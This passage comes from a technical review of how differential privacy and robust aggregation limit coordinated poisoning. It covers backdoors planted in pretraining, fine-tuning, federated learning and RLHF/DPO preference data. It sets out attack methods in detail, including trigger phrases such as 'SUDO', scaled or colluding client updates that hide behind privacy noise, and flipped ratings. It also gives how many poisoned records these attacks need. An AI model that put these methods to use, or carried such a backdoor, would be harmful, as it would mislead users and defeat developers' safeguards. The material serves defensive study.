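The same arithmetic can be applied to VaultGemma. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. If every sequence pushed the model in exactly the same direction, together they would move it by about eight standard deviations of the noise. Nobody has reported trying this attack on a privately pretrained model. The assumption of perfect alignment greatly favors the attackers, and an experiment with planted facts suggests that the real effect would be much smaller.

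### Protection or a failure to learn

Ramesh and colleagues invented 30 facts about imaginary places, such as the capital of "zephyria", and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to complete them. They divided the facts into six groups of five, which appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times in each pass through the data. Training lasted 15 passes, so the most frequent facts appeared 900 times. The researchers counted a group as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

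Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared only once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, even at 60 repetitions. At ε = 1311, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, the paper gives two thresholds for the pretrained model, 30 repetitions in one sentence and 7 in another. The lower figure seems more likely, because the paper contrasts it with 30 for a GPT-2 that started from random weights and calls the gap stark.

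A group that repeated one claim 900 times could not get the model to state it, but this resistance is less remarkable than it first seems because the training set was tiny. Five facts at each of the six frequencies add up to only 580 sentences per pass, so a fact with 60 repetitions made up about a tenth of the data. In Waheed and colleagues' experiment, a group with half that share had almost complete control at ε = 1.

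The toy formula also fails badly here. At ε = 6, it predicts that 60 aligned sentences give a push of more than 70 standard deviations of the noise, yet the model didn't learn the fact. The formula leaves out the noise in tens of millions of other parameters, and each batch had only about 64 sentences to counter it. The total noise in a single step was probably more than a hundred times as large as the largest push a whole batch could give. With that much noise, the model can hardly learn anything from either honest or planted sentences.

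These runs are weak evidence of protection because every sentence in the training set stated one of the facts, and the private model at ε ≤ 13 learned none of them. The runs don't show that the model would have learned honest content without learning a planted claim.

The language-model backdoor is better evidence, because the same private model learned its real task. At ε = 8, it resisted 67 poisoned sentences and still classified about 94% of clean ones correctly. Razmi and colleagues' image classifier likewise resisted 500 poisoned images while staying within three points of its normal accuracy. Both models were extensively pretrained on public data, and each had thousands of clean examples of a single simple distinction, so private training could preserve that common pattern while losing the rare poisoned one.

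The private model would presumably lose a rare honest pattern too. A few dozen accurate sentences about an uncommon disease, or in a minority dialect, might have as little effect as the 67 sentences containing "cf". An experiment could check this by adding equal numbers of honest and poisoned examples of equally rare patterns and comparing how well the private model learns each. If it loses both at the same rate, the method is suppressing rare patterns in general, including knowledge that only a few contributors can supply.

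Large private models show a milder version of this loss. Ramesh and colleagues repeated their article-writing test on scientific topics with several pretrained models. The real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and 39.1% for the largest GPT-2. The articles all date from after 2020, so they were probably in VaultGemma's training data and could not have been in GPT-2's. VaultGemma had evidently learned a great deal of language, but it scored about the same as GPT-2 on this measure.

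The choice of metric also matters. Waheed and colleagues cite a 2021 workshop paper in which Jagielski and Oprea compared poisoned private models with a clean model trained without privacy. By that comparison, private models could do worse than undefended ones, because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records. This comparison is useful to a developer who cares about the total number of mistakes, because measuring only how often a trigger works leaves out the mistakes that privacy itself causes.

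Private fine-tuning also leaves earlier learning largely intact. After Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J privately, it was about as accurate as before on topics from its original, non-private training. A backdoor from that earlier stage might also survive. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened their language-switching backdoor only slowly, and the small, noisy updates of private fine-tuning may well weaken it even less. Fine-tuning with differential privacy limits only the influence of the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't limit the influence of a group that has already placed its 250 documents in the public text used for pretraining.

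## Experiments on backdoors in federated learning

In federated learning, users' devices, or clients, do part of the training, so a hostile client can send the server any change to the model instead of only choosing training examples. In early experiments, one such client could plant a backdoor in a single round if the server didn't limit the size of its contribution. With a limit and some noise, attackers needed about 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. Noise added by the devices themselves is a less reliable defence, and a coordinated group can use it to hide its attack.

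### Where the noise goes

In a training round, as Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) describe it in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the server picks m clients at random and sends them the current model G. Client i trains briefly on its own data, arrives at a slightly different model Lᵢ, and returns the difference Lᵢ − G, which is its update. In the simplest version, the server adds the average update to the old model:

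new G = G + (1/m) · [(L₁ − G) + … + (Lₘ − G)].

User-level DP, which the certificates of Xie and colleagues use, is one of two main ways to apply differential privacy to this process. The server clips each update to a maximum length S and adds noise to the average of the m updates. One client can then move the average by at most S/m, and k clients by at most kS/m. Users have to trust the server, which sees their updates before it adds the noise.

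Under sample-level DP, each client runs DP-SGD on its own data and sends the noisy result. Users don't have to trust the server, but the guarantee covers single examples, not everything a user contributes. The guarantee also depends on each client following the procedure, and a malicious client can skip the clipping and the noise.

Some researchers also test "weak" DP, in which the server clips updates and adds only a little noise, to disrupt attacks rather than protect privacy. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) explain in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* that the resulting ε is very large.

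| Setting | Who adds the noise | What the guarantee covers | Can a client escape the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-level DP | Server | Everything one client contributes | No |
| Sample-level DP | Each device | One example on a device | Yes |
| Weak DP | Server | Too weak to be useful | No |

### One client, or fifty in a thousand

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word in posts by about 83,000 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. The attacker wanted the model to finish certain sentences with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Several of the sentences promoted brands. Such a backdoor works without a strange trigger because ordinary users type the opening words themselves. It is closer to changing what a model recommends than a backdoor triggered by a meaningless marker, though each one affects only one sentence.

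Averaging normally dilutes one client's update a hundredfold, so the attacker scaled up the update until it outweighed everyone else's. After one malicious client took part in one round, the model almost always completed the sentence as the attacker wanted, and it predicted other words as accurately as before. The effect faded as honest users continued training the model. It faded faster when the sentence's opening words were common, probably because honest users' own sentences overwrote it. An attacker could also plant ten such sentences at once, with at least 90% success on each.

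When Bagdasaryan and colleagues let attackers take part repeatedly, 8 malicious clients out of 80,000 were enough to reach an average success rate of 50%. The attack required far more malicious clients when they trained normally on poisoned text without scaling their updates. The paper puts that number at 400 in one place and at 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, in another.

The researchers then tested user-level clipping and noise with 1,000 clients per round. The attackers knew the clipping length and scaled their updates to just below it. The backdoor still worked for some sentences if the attackers controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round. At a clipping length of 15, the attack failed for five of the ten sentences because they required longer updates. Stricter clipping and heavier noise could stop the attack altogether but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy at predicting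 ordinary text.

The limit kS/m roughly explains the 5% figure. To move the model by a distance R in one round, a group needs at least

k = mR/S

clients. The paper reports that the "delicious" backdoor took an update of length 53.3 after the attacker had multiplied it by 80, so the model itself had to move by about 0.67. With 1,000 clients per round and a clipping length of 15, that takes about 45 clients. The rarer ending "palatable" would take about 75. With "tastes" in place of "is", which makes the opening words rarer, "delicious" would take about 23. The calculation ignores noise and any progress made in other rounds.

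In most of the tests, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction, about two-thirds of the 0.015 by which one client could move the average. With ten times as much noise, the attack could still reach 25% success. Bagdasaryan and colleagues don't report ε, so their results show how clipping and noise affect an attack but not how much a particular privacy guarantee helps.

Because the server picks clients at random, a group with slightly less than 5% of all clients will sometimes have at least 50 in a round. A group with 4% would do so in about one round in 15. But in a system with 10 million users, even 5% is 500,000 clients. At the old prices that Cao and colleagues quote for phone-verified accounts, that many would cost $15,000 to $250,000, if an account were all it took to join the training.

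### Whether weak noise is enough

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person, training on data from 30 people in each round. The attackers tried to make the model read 7s written by up to 50 chosen people as 1s. Unlike in the earlier work, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

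Without a defence, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the attackers' share of the clients. Success was high when attackers made up 3.3% of clients (about 112 people), an average of one per round, and declined once the share fell below 1%. Clipping updates to length 3 almost eliminated the backdoor, even when every round included an attacker who knew the limit. Naseri and colleagues report that the backdoor's success in this experiment fell from 89% to 5%. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, because most honest updates were shorter than 2.

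A looser limit of 5 weakened the attack but did not stop it, and adding a little noise weakened it further. At that limit, one client could move the average of 30 updates by at most about 0.17. The noise was 0.025, which the paper calls a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. If it is a standard deviation, the noise in any one direction was only about a seventh of the most that one client could move the average, and the formal privacy protection was very weak. Sun and colleagues warned that better attacks might exist.

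*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested backdoors on inputs that are natural but rare, so that honest clients would have little data to contradict the attackers. In one test, the attackers tried to make the model label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and in another, judge positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The experiments used between 200 and 80,000 clients. In the main tests of defences, one malicious client took part in every tenth round. Attackers who tuned their updates to the limit on length got past clipping, weak noise and three rules for filtering or down-weighting unusual updates.

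The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because their attackers had different goals. Sun and colleagues chose a behaviour that honest clients' data could contradict, while Wang and colleagues chose one that almost no honest data addressed. The attack weakened when Wang and colleagues gave some of the rare examples, correctly labelled, to honest clients, but it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of them. These results fit the distinction between a rare trigger and a contested opinion.

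Wang and colleagues could stop the Southwest backdoor with stronger noise, but the noise also made the model less accurate in general, and most of all on correctly labelled Southwest planes. The noise thus interfered with learning both false and correct labels for a rare kind of plane. This result comes close to providing the comparison between rare honest patterns and rare poisoned ones that the central experiments lacked.

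Naseri and colleagues tested noise levels that give a more meaningful guarantee. They trained a digit classifier with 2,400 clients, 24 per round, one of them malicious. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Clipping only | 37% |
| Weak DP | 16% |
| Sample-level DP on devices, ε = 3 | 10% |
| User-level DP at the server, ε = 3 | 6% |

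The researchers describe the loss of accuracy under both forms of DP as limited. Clipping alone did much worse here than in Sun and colleagues' best case, so it isn't reliable without careful tuning. User-level DP did best, although at ε = 3 its formal guarantee would allow even one client to raise the chance of a behaviour from 1% to 20%. As in the central experiments, private training gave much more protection than its formal guarantee implies.

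The 10% result for sample-level DP seems to depend on the attacker's device adding noise like everyone else's. Naseri and colleagues also found that if only the honest clients add noise, the backdoor can work better than it would with no privacy at all. This is probably because noise makes the honest updates less effective at correcting the model, while the attacker's update keeps its full strength. Assuming that the attacker's device adds noise may be realistic if the attacker can change the data on a phone but not its training software, but it is not realistic if the attacker controls the whole device or runs fake clients on a server.

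### Many clients under one actor

In 2018, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed FoolsGold, a defence against an actor who controls many clients. Honest users have different data and so send different updates, whereas fake clients that share a goal tend to send similar ones. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar, so extra fake clients add less influence. This addresses extra accounts, which user-level DP leaves open. But real people who coordinate, or who share an unusual interest, could also send similar updates and be given less weight.

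Members of a group can also divide the work of planting a backdoor. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 14 of 100 clients different parts of a visual trigger to teach the model. Each of the 14 sent one poisoned update. After 120 more rounds of training, the attack's success rate was 9 to 57 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than that of an earlier attack that divided the trigger more simply. Honest training usually removes a backdoor over time, so a more durable backdoor lets a group influence a model long after its last contribution. Liu and colleagues report that existing defences, including DP, did not effectively stop the attack.

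Attackers can exploit the privacy procedure itself. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*. Each client added its own noise, and one attacker controlled 20 of the 100 clients. Honest clients used a budget of ε = 8. The attacker's clients used ε = 0.3, as if to protect privacy more strongly, which made their noise about 27 times as large. If all the noise were independent, the total noise in the average would be about 12 times as large as without the attack.

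Jiang and colleagues tested plain averaging and two rules that are more robust than it, Krum and Trimmed Mean. Krum uses the single update that lies closest to the others, while Trimmed Mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. The attacker adjusted the noise to the rule in use. The table gives the share of test images that the model misclassified after 50 rounds. The digit and photograph models had different designs.

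| Rule | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3% | 90% | 59% | 91% |
| Krum | 3% | 14% | 59% | 63% |
| Trimmed Mean | 3% | 85% | 59% | 65% |

With ten classes, a 90% error rate is no better than random guessing. The attacker stopped the model from learning but did not steer it toward any particular behavior. A developer would notice the damage at once, whereas a good backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

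Jiang and colleagues also propose a defence. When the model improves more slowly than expected, the server splits the clients in half, checks which half produces a worse model, and repeats the process on that half until only a few suspects remain, which it then excludes. This brought the error rates back to 3% and 59%. It is unclear why it worked so well, because the search removes only about a tenth of the clients, while a fifth were malicious. The server also relies on clients to report how well each candidate model performs, and fake clients could lie. A backdoor that doesn't slow the model's progress would never trigger the search.

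### Hiding behind the noise

Most defences that inspect updates look for ones that stand out. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that privacy noise makes malicious updates hard to tell from honest ones, and that colluding clients can exploit this. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has accepted the paper for 2027. Three of the researchers also worked on the 2025 detector for false private reports.

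The researchers first compared how similar pairs of updates were. Without privacy noise, malicious updates pointed in nearly the same direction and differed visibly from honest ones. Once every client had added noise, any two updates looked almost unrelated, whoever had sent them. Independent random noise has this effect in models with many parameters because two random vectors with a million coordinates are almost exactly at right angles. The FoolsGold defence was not tested, but it relies on the same similarity between malicious updates, so heavy noise on the devices would probably make it ineffective too.

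The main experiments used 120 clients, with 30 taking part in each round, six of them malicious. The researchers compared three kinds of attacker. The first planted a backdoor but added noise as instructed, the second skipped the noise, and the third coordinated their updates to use the noise as cover. The table gives the attack success rates for handwritten digits at ε = 5, when devices held different mixes of digits.

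| Defence | Attackers add noise as instructed | Attackers skip the noise | Attackers collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Flame | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| MESAS | 80% | 100% | 98% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSight and Flame were good at catching attackers who skipped the noise, because those attackers' updates stood out. No defence caught the colluding group. The version of Krum in this table, which keeps several updates instead of one, accepted 97% of the group's updates and only 42% of the honest ones.

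Across four datasets (digits, two sets of photographs and a set of tweets) and all six defences, the colluding attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Attackers who followed the privacy procedure succeeded 57.5% of the time, and those who skipped the noise succeeded 51.9% of the time. The privacy budget, which Li and colleagues call moderate, was ε = 5 for the digits and tweets but ε = 20 for at least one of the photograph datasets, and ε = 20 is a very weak formal guarantee.

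The digit results are the most convincing because those models were about 90% accurate. The tweet models classified only about 53% to 67% of tweets correctly on a yes-or-no task, where guessing would give 50%. In the additional tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was between 19% and 36%. We can learn little about models that people would use from a backdoor in a model that has barely learned its main task.

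The attackers' share was also large, at one client in five, whereas Wang and colleagues attacked successfully with one malicious client every tenth round. The MESAS defence held the success rate on digits to 4% when two clients colluded in each round, but the rate rose to 93% with four. When the server chose clients at random, members of a group with 5% of all clients were often not in the same round, so the group succeeded only 21% to 72% of the time on digits, depending on the defence. A group with 10% succeeded at least 81% of the time.

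Stricter privacy didn't reliably help. At ε = 1, the colluding group succeeded at least 98% of the time on the digits task against every defence. At ε = 10, Krum, Flame and FreqFed all cut the success rate to below 15%, because the weaker noise did less to hide the malicious updates. The other three defences also failed at ε = 10. So for some defences, a developer could make the group easier to catch by giving honest users less privacy.

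These results concern sample-level DP that the clients apply themselves. Each client had about 500 digit images, and half of a malicious client's images carried the trigger, far more than a guarantee for single images covers. Even when malicious clients added the required noise, the backdoor's success rate without any other defence rose from 41% with two of them per round to 82% with four and 97% with six.

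The attack does not carry over directly to user-level DP at the server. If devices send updates without noise, malicious clients have no noise to hide their changes, and the server's clipping limits each client's influence. Li and colleagues leave open what would happen if devices added enough noise to protect everything a user contributes, instead of single examples. That noise could also hide changes made by a group of malicious clients.

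### Inspecting updates or keeping them private

A server has to see individual updates to look for suspicious ones, but an update can reveal a good deal about the data used to compute it. Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of all updates in a round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server then can't tell whether the sum includes a malicious update, or who sent it. FoolsGold and all six defences that Li and colleagues tested would stop working under secure aggregation.

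Secure aggregation also complicates clipping. The server can't see individual updates, so it can't shorten them. It has to trust each device to do the clipping, and a malicious device could skip it. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which let a device prove that its update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it. In 2019 they described using these proofs efficiently in federated learning as an open research problem. Without some such check, a system can claim user-level DP for its honest users but still not limit the size of a malicious user's update.

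Checking the finished model instead of the updates won't always reveal a backdoor. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a neural network differs anywhere from the function it should compute is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. They also show that a backdoor can be triggered by such a small fraction of possible inputs that common search methods will almost certainly miss it.

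Even without secure aggregation, rules that favour typical updates disadvantage users with unusual data. In one test by Wang and colleagues, an honest client had 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. Krum rejected that client's updates along with the attacker's, and the resulting model recognized those planes poorly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that replacing the average with a median lowered the accuracy of their word-prediction model from 19.3% to 16.2%, even with no attack. Language varies widely between users, and the median discards much of that variety.

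Adding such rules to private training can reduce accuracy much more. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all six defences had little effect on accuracy when nobody attacked and every device had a similar mix of digits. The table shows the harder case, in which devices had different mixes of digits and six devices per round planted a backdoor while adding noise as instructed.

| Defence | Accuracy at ε = 5 | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
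|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 79% |
| DeepSight | 88% | 79% |
| Krum | 90% | 65% |
| Flame | 88% | 55% |
| MESAS | 83% | 69% |
| FreqFed | 89% | 64% |
| FLShield | 87% | 11% |

At ε = 5, most of the defences barely reduce accuracy. At ε = 1, five of the six reduce it by between 11 and 68 percentage points. This is probably because the average needs many honest updates to cancel out their noise, and a defence that discards updates leaves fewer of them. Under heavy noise, the defence also can't identify which updates to discard.

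Li and colleagues looked for ways to stop the colluding group and found none without a serious drawback. Discarding updates at random reduced accuracy more than it reduced the attack. A strict deadline might exclude colluding clients, because coordination takes time, but it would mostly exclude people with slow devices. They estimated that an honest client would need about 5.9 seconds per round and a colluding one about 6.7, and real phones and connections differ by much more than that.

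The researchers also tried adding user-level noise at the server on top of the noise from the devices. At the strictest setting, this reduced the attack's success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but the model's accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, about the level of guessing. Honest updates received both layers of noise, while the colluding clients' updates received only the server's. A developer could avoid the double noise by adding noise only at the server. This would also remove the device noise that hides the attack, but users would then have to trust the server with their updates. Some newer methods, such as DP-BREM (2025), combine privacy and resistance to malicious clients in a single aggregation rule. Li and colleagues did not test their attack against DP-BREM.

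## Evidence on shifting values through preference and feedback data

People who rate a chatbot's answers probably have more influence over its values, per contribution, than people who supply text or lend their devices for training. In models trained without differential privacy, a few hundred malicious ratings have been enough to plant a trigger, and sometimes to change the model's behaviour without one. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether a coordinated group can shift the general opinions or priorities of a language model trained with differential privacy.

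### How ratings change a model

A rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, often with an algorithm called PPO. Most systems link scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

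e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is the score. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model, so that preferred answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely. A related method, KTO, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer.

Values are especially vulnerable at this stage because raters judge which answer is better, often where no fact settles the question. A group also has far less data to outweigh than in pretraining. Anthropic's public set of harmlessness comparisons, which several of the experiments below use, has only about 42,500 entries. And the model can usually write both answers already, so raters only have to change which one it favours.

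### What 21 raters can do

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons on one contested question, and raters prefer answer A to answer B by 520 to 480. If 21 of A's supporters agree to switch sides, B wins by 501 to 499. A group that added new accounts instead would need 41 of them for B to win.

The effect on the model can be larger than the change in votes. If raters prefer answer A to answer B by 520 to 480, the Bradley–Terry scores that fit this split differ by ln(520/480), or about 0.08. RLHF and DPO both keep the model close to its starting version, and β sets how strongly they do so. In the ideal solution, the model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, a model that began evenly split between the two answers would give A 69% of the time. If 21 raters switched from A to B, it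 would give A 49% of the time.

Now suppose the developer makes the vote count private by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 1/ε votes.

| Raters who switch | Votes for A and B | Model gives answer A | Private count favours B, ε = 1 | Private count favours B, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520–480 | 69% | almost never | 18% |
| 21 | 499–501 | 49% | 82% | 52% |
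| 40 | 480–520 | 31% | almost always | 82% |

At ε = 1, the noise almost never hides a majority of 40 votes, and at ε = 0.05 it hides one 18% of the time. These rates are the same whether the majority is honest or was created by 40 contributors switching their votes, because the effect of the noise depends on the size of the majority and not on how it came about.

The 21 raters produce only a two-vote lead, which the noise can easily reverse. At ε = 0.05, group privacy limits the chance that B wins to 53%, and the raters achieve 52%. Real reward models learn from many questions together, so comparisons on related subjects would also affect the scores.

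### Triggers planted through ratings

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated raters who wrote harmful requests ending in "SUDO" and marked the more harmful answer as better. When these raters supplied 212 comparisons, 0.5% of the total, the reward model's accuracy at picking the less harmful answer fell from 75% to 44% on requests containing "SUDO". Its accuracy on other requests hardly changed.

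The language model was harder to corrupt. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the trigger worked only when the attackers supplied about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. One likely reason is that the attackers could not choose the answers the language model generated during reinforcement learning, so it had to produce harmful answers before the corrupted reward model could reinforce them. A narrower attack on requests about murder worked at 3%. The experiments assume that the developer reuses the raters' prompts in reinforcement learning and doesn't check for malicious labels.

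DPO trains a language model directly on preference comparisons, so an attack doesn't have to work through a separate reward model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train 22 language models on data in which 3% of the comparisons had been altered. The altered prompts ended in a trigger phrase, "What do you think?", and the preferred answers mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger raised the rate of these mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently safer. Without the trigger, the rate usually changed by less than 2 points, although Llama-2-13B's rate of Starbucks mentions changed by 16.

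Fu and colleagues also flipped 5% of the comparisons in another dataset to make models less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions when the trigger was present. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points across models, but honesty scores fell by at most 12. Honesty is closer to a value than a brand name is, but this attack still affects only prompts that contain the trigger.

Methods designed for unreliable raters don't necessarily help against organized ones. rDPO, a version of DPO, corrects for random labelling errors, but in a test by Fu and colleagues it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. Random mistakes partly cancel out, whereas a group's flipped labels all push the same way. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) therefore develops versions of DPO for attackers who choose their flips strategically. According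 to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), choosing flips this way is difficult because the effect of a flipped comparison on the finished model is indirect and hard to predict.

### Attacks spread over several training stages

Before preference training, developers usually fine-tune a model on example conversations. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models comply with harmful requests by poisoning both stages with the same trigger, an ordinary sentence asking for an honest answer.

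Poisoning 2% of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data, or 90 examples, made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training with either PPO or DPO then brought the success rate close to zero. Flipping 5% of the comparisons used to train the reward model also had almost no effect by itself. When the researchers combined the two attacks and trained with PPO, the attack succeeded on the larger models, though they describe the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, as resistant. Clean preference training had suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning without removing it, and the corrupted reward model brought it back.

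Under DPO, the attack worked when only the comparisons were poisoned. On the smallest model, flipping 1.5% of them gave a success rate of 92.8%, and flipping 2%, or about 850 records, gave 100%. When 0.5% of the refusals were also poisoned, flipping 1% of the comparisons was enough to reach 100%, which reduced the total to about 450 poisoned records.

When Sanderson and colleagues simulated separate attackers with different triggers instead of a shared one, the attack on the reward model had almost no effect after PPO. With DPO, the trigger from the comparisons still worked well.

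A privacy guarantee would therefore have to cover every training stage to which the group can contribute data. If fine-tuning satisfies ε₁-differential privacy and preference training satisfies ε₂-differential privacy, then, ignoring δ, a group with k₁ records in the first dataset and k₂ in the second can change the probability of an outcome by at most a factor of e^(k₁ε₁ + k₂ε₂).

### Changing behaviour without a trigger

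Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, came closer to a general shift, with an attacker who could only send prompts and vote on replies, as an ordinary user can. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, then gives the false reply a thumbs-up and the true one a thumbs-down. The model has to give the false reply sometimes so that the attacker can reward it, but not always, because then the votes would change little.

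The researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with KTO. Some of the false claims concerned an invented animal called a wag. On two-option questions without the coin-flip instruction, the model chose the false claims 51% of the time, up from 5%. It chose them 65% of the time when the attacker had added the target question to the poisoned prompts.

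In free text, the model mostly kept its original answers about the invented animal. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of those answers contained the attacker's content. Insecure code was much easier to promote. With 200 poisoned examples favouring code that skips a security check, the model wrote such code in 60% of open-ended tasks.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor a behavior it can already produce than to replace what it has learned with a new claim. If they are right, a model's opinions may be easier to shift than its factual claims, because its training data usually includes several sides of a contested question. However, the experiments didn't test opinions.

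The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. With 100 votes for false financial news among 10,000 ordinary examples, the model chose the false headlines 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues think the ordinary examples did little to counteract the poison because they were about other subjects. Honest votes on a contested question would be about the same subject as the poisoned ones.

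The attack's effect also depended on the training method. It looks much weaker with DPO than with KTO, although the paper describes the two sets of results as comparable. With DPO, the model chose the false claim in 11% of two-option questions and gave it in 5% of free answers.

User-level DP would be a good defense against this threat if one person cast all 200 votes from one account, but not if the votes came from 200 accounts.

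### Privacy and corrupted ratings in theory

A few theoretical papers study private preference learning with corrupted ratings. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that much recent work on private preference learning uses label differential privacy, which protects only the rater's choice. The "SUDO" and coin-flip attacks also relied on choosing the prompts, which label differential privacy doesn't cover.

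Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, assume that an answer's true score is a weighted sum of known features. Each choice goes through randomized response, the method of the private vote described earlier. An adversary may inspect the whole dataset and set a share α of the labels to any value, so the corrupt raters can coordinate fully. If the comparisons cover all the features well, the RLHF model's average true score falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

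α + c(ε)/√n

when raters lie but their devices still randomize the answer, and

c(ε)·α + c(ε)/√n

when they tamper with the answer after randomization. Here n is the number of comparisons, and both formulas omit a logarithm. The factor c(ε) is (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1. More data shrinks the second term in each formula, but the corruption term stays the same as long as the group keeps its share.

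Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, also consider a trusted developer who protects the prompt, the answers and the choice together. Their bound is proportional to

(1 + 1/√ε)/√n + √α,

again without a logarithm. The costs of privacy and corruption simply add up, so in this bound stricter privacy neither amplifies the group's effect nor reduces it. The algorithm behind the result scores every possible model and draws one at random, strongly favouring good scores, much as McSherry and Talwar's seller draws a price. No efficient way to do this exists for a large language model.

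In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2025) reduce the corruption term from √α to α when raters lie before their choices are randomized. With 1% corrupt labels, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. They also prove bounds for online training, in which the model generates new answers for people to rate as it learns.

These last two papers assume a weaker adversary than Zhou, Wu and Orabona do. In their models, each label independently has a chance α of coming from a corrupt source. This roughly fits a group that agrees in advance how to vote and receives its comparisons at random, but not one that inspects the data and corrupts the most useful comparisons.

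These bounds use the average score over all prompts, which measures general behaviour better than a trigger's success rate does. But they are far too loose for a developer to work out a safe group size from them. The constant in *SquareχPO* includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible score. If R is 5, this factor alone is about 22,000.

Protecting labels with differential privacy can also weaken learning from honest feedback. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 38,821 training comparisons, the private method's win rate was 53% at ε = 0.1 and 61% at ε = 2, compared with 70% for DPO without privacy.

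None of these studies tests a coordinated attempt to change the answers of a language model trained with differential privacy across many questions about values. Waheed and colleagues' poisoned film-review classifier comes closest, but the attack used a trigger and the classifier had only two possible outputs.

### Splitting the data among separate models

A developer can limit a group's influence without differential privacy by dividing the training data among separate models that vote on the output, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends this method from predicting labels to generating text. The models vote on each token, and all of them continue from the winning token. Each training record affects only one model, so changing k records can't alter a winning token that leads the runner-up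 by at least 2k + 1 votes.

Free text is harder to certify than a label because one changed token affects everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish two guarantees. Stability means that a group of contributors can't change any token in a passage. Validity means that the group can't make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase, even if it can change the wording in other ways.

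The guarantees were strongest when the model had to choose a software tool. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples among 500 models. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The combined system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for a model without this training. Running all 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3.

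The preference-training experiments used 20 models, which can certify against at most nine changed comparisons even when all the models agree. Under simple majority voting, one changed comparison could not alter roughly the first six tokens of an answer, on average. With nine changes, that guarantee covered an average of half a token or less. The validity guarantee, that the group cannot force a specified unsafe response, lasted longer, covering the first eight or nine tokens on average even with nine changes.

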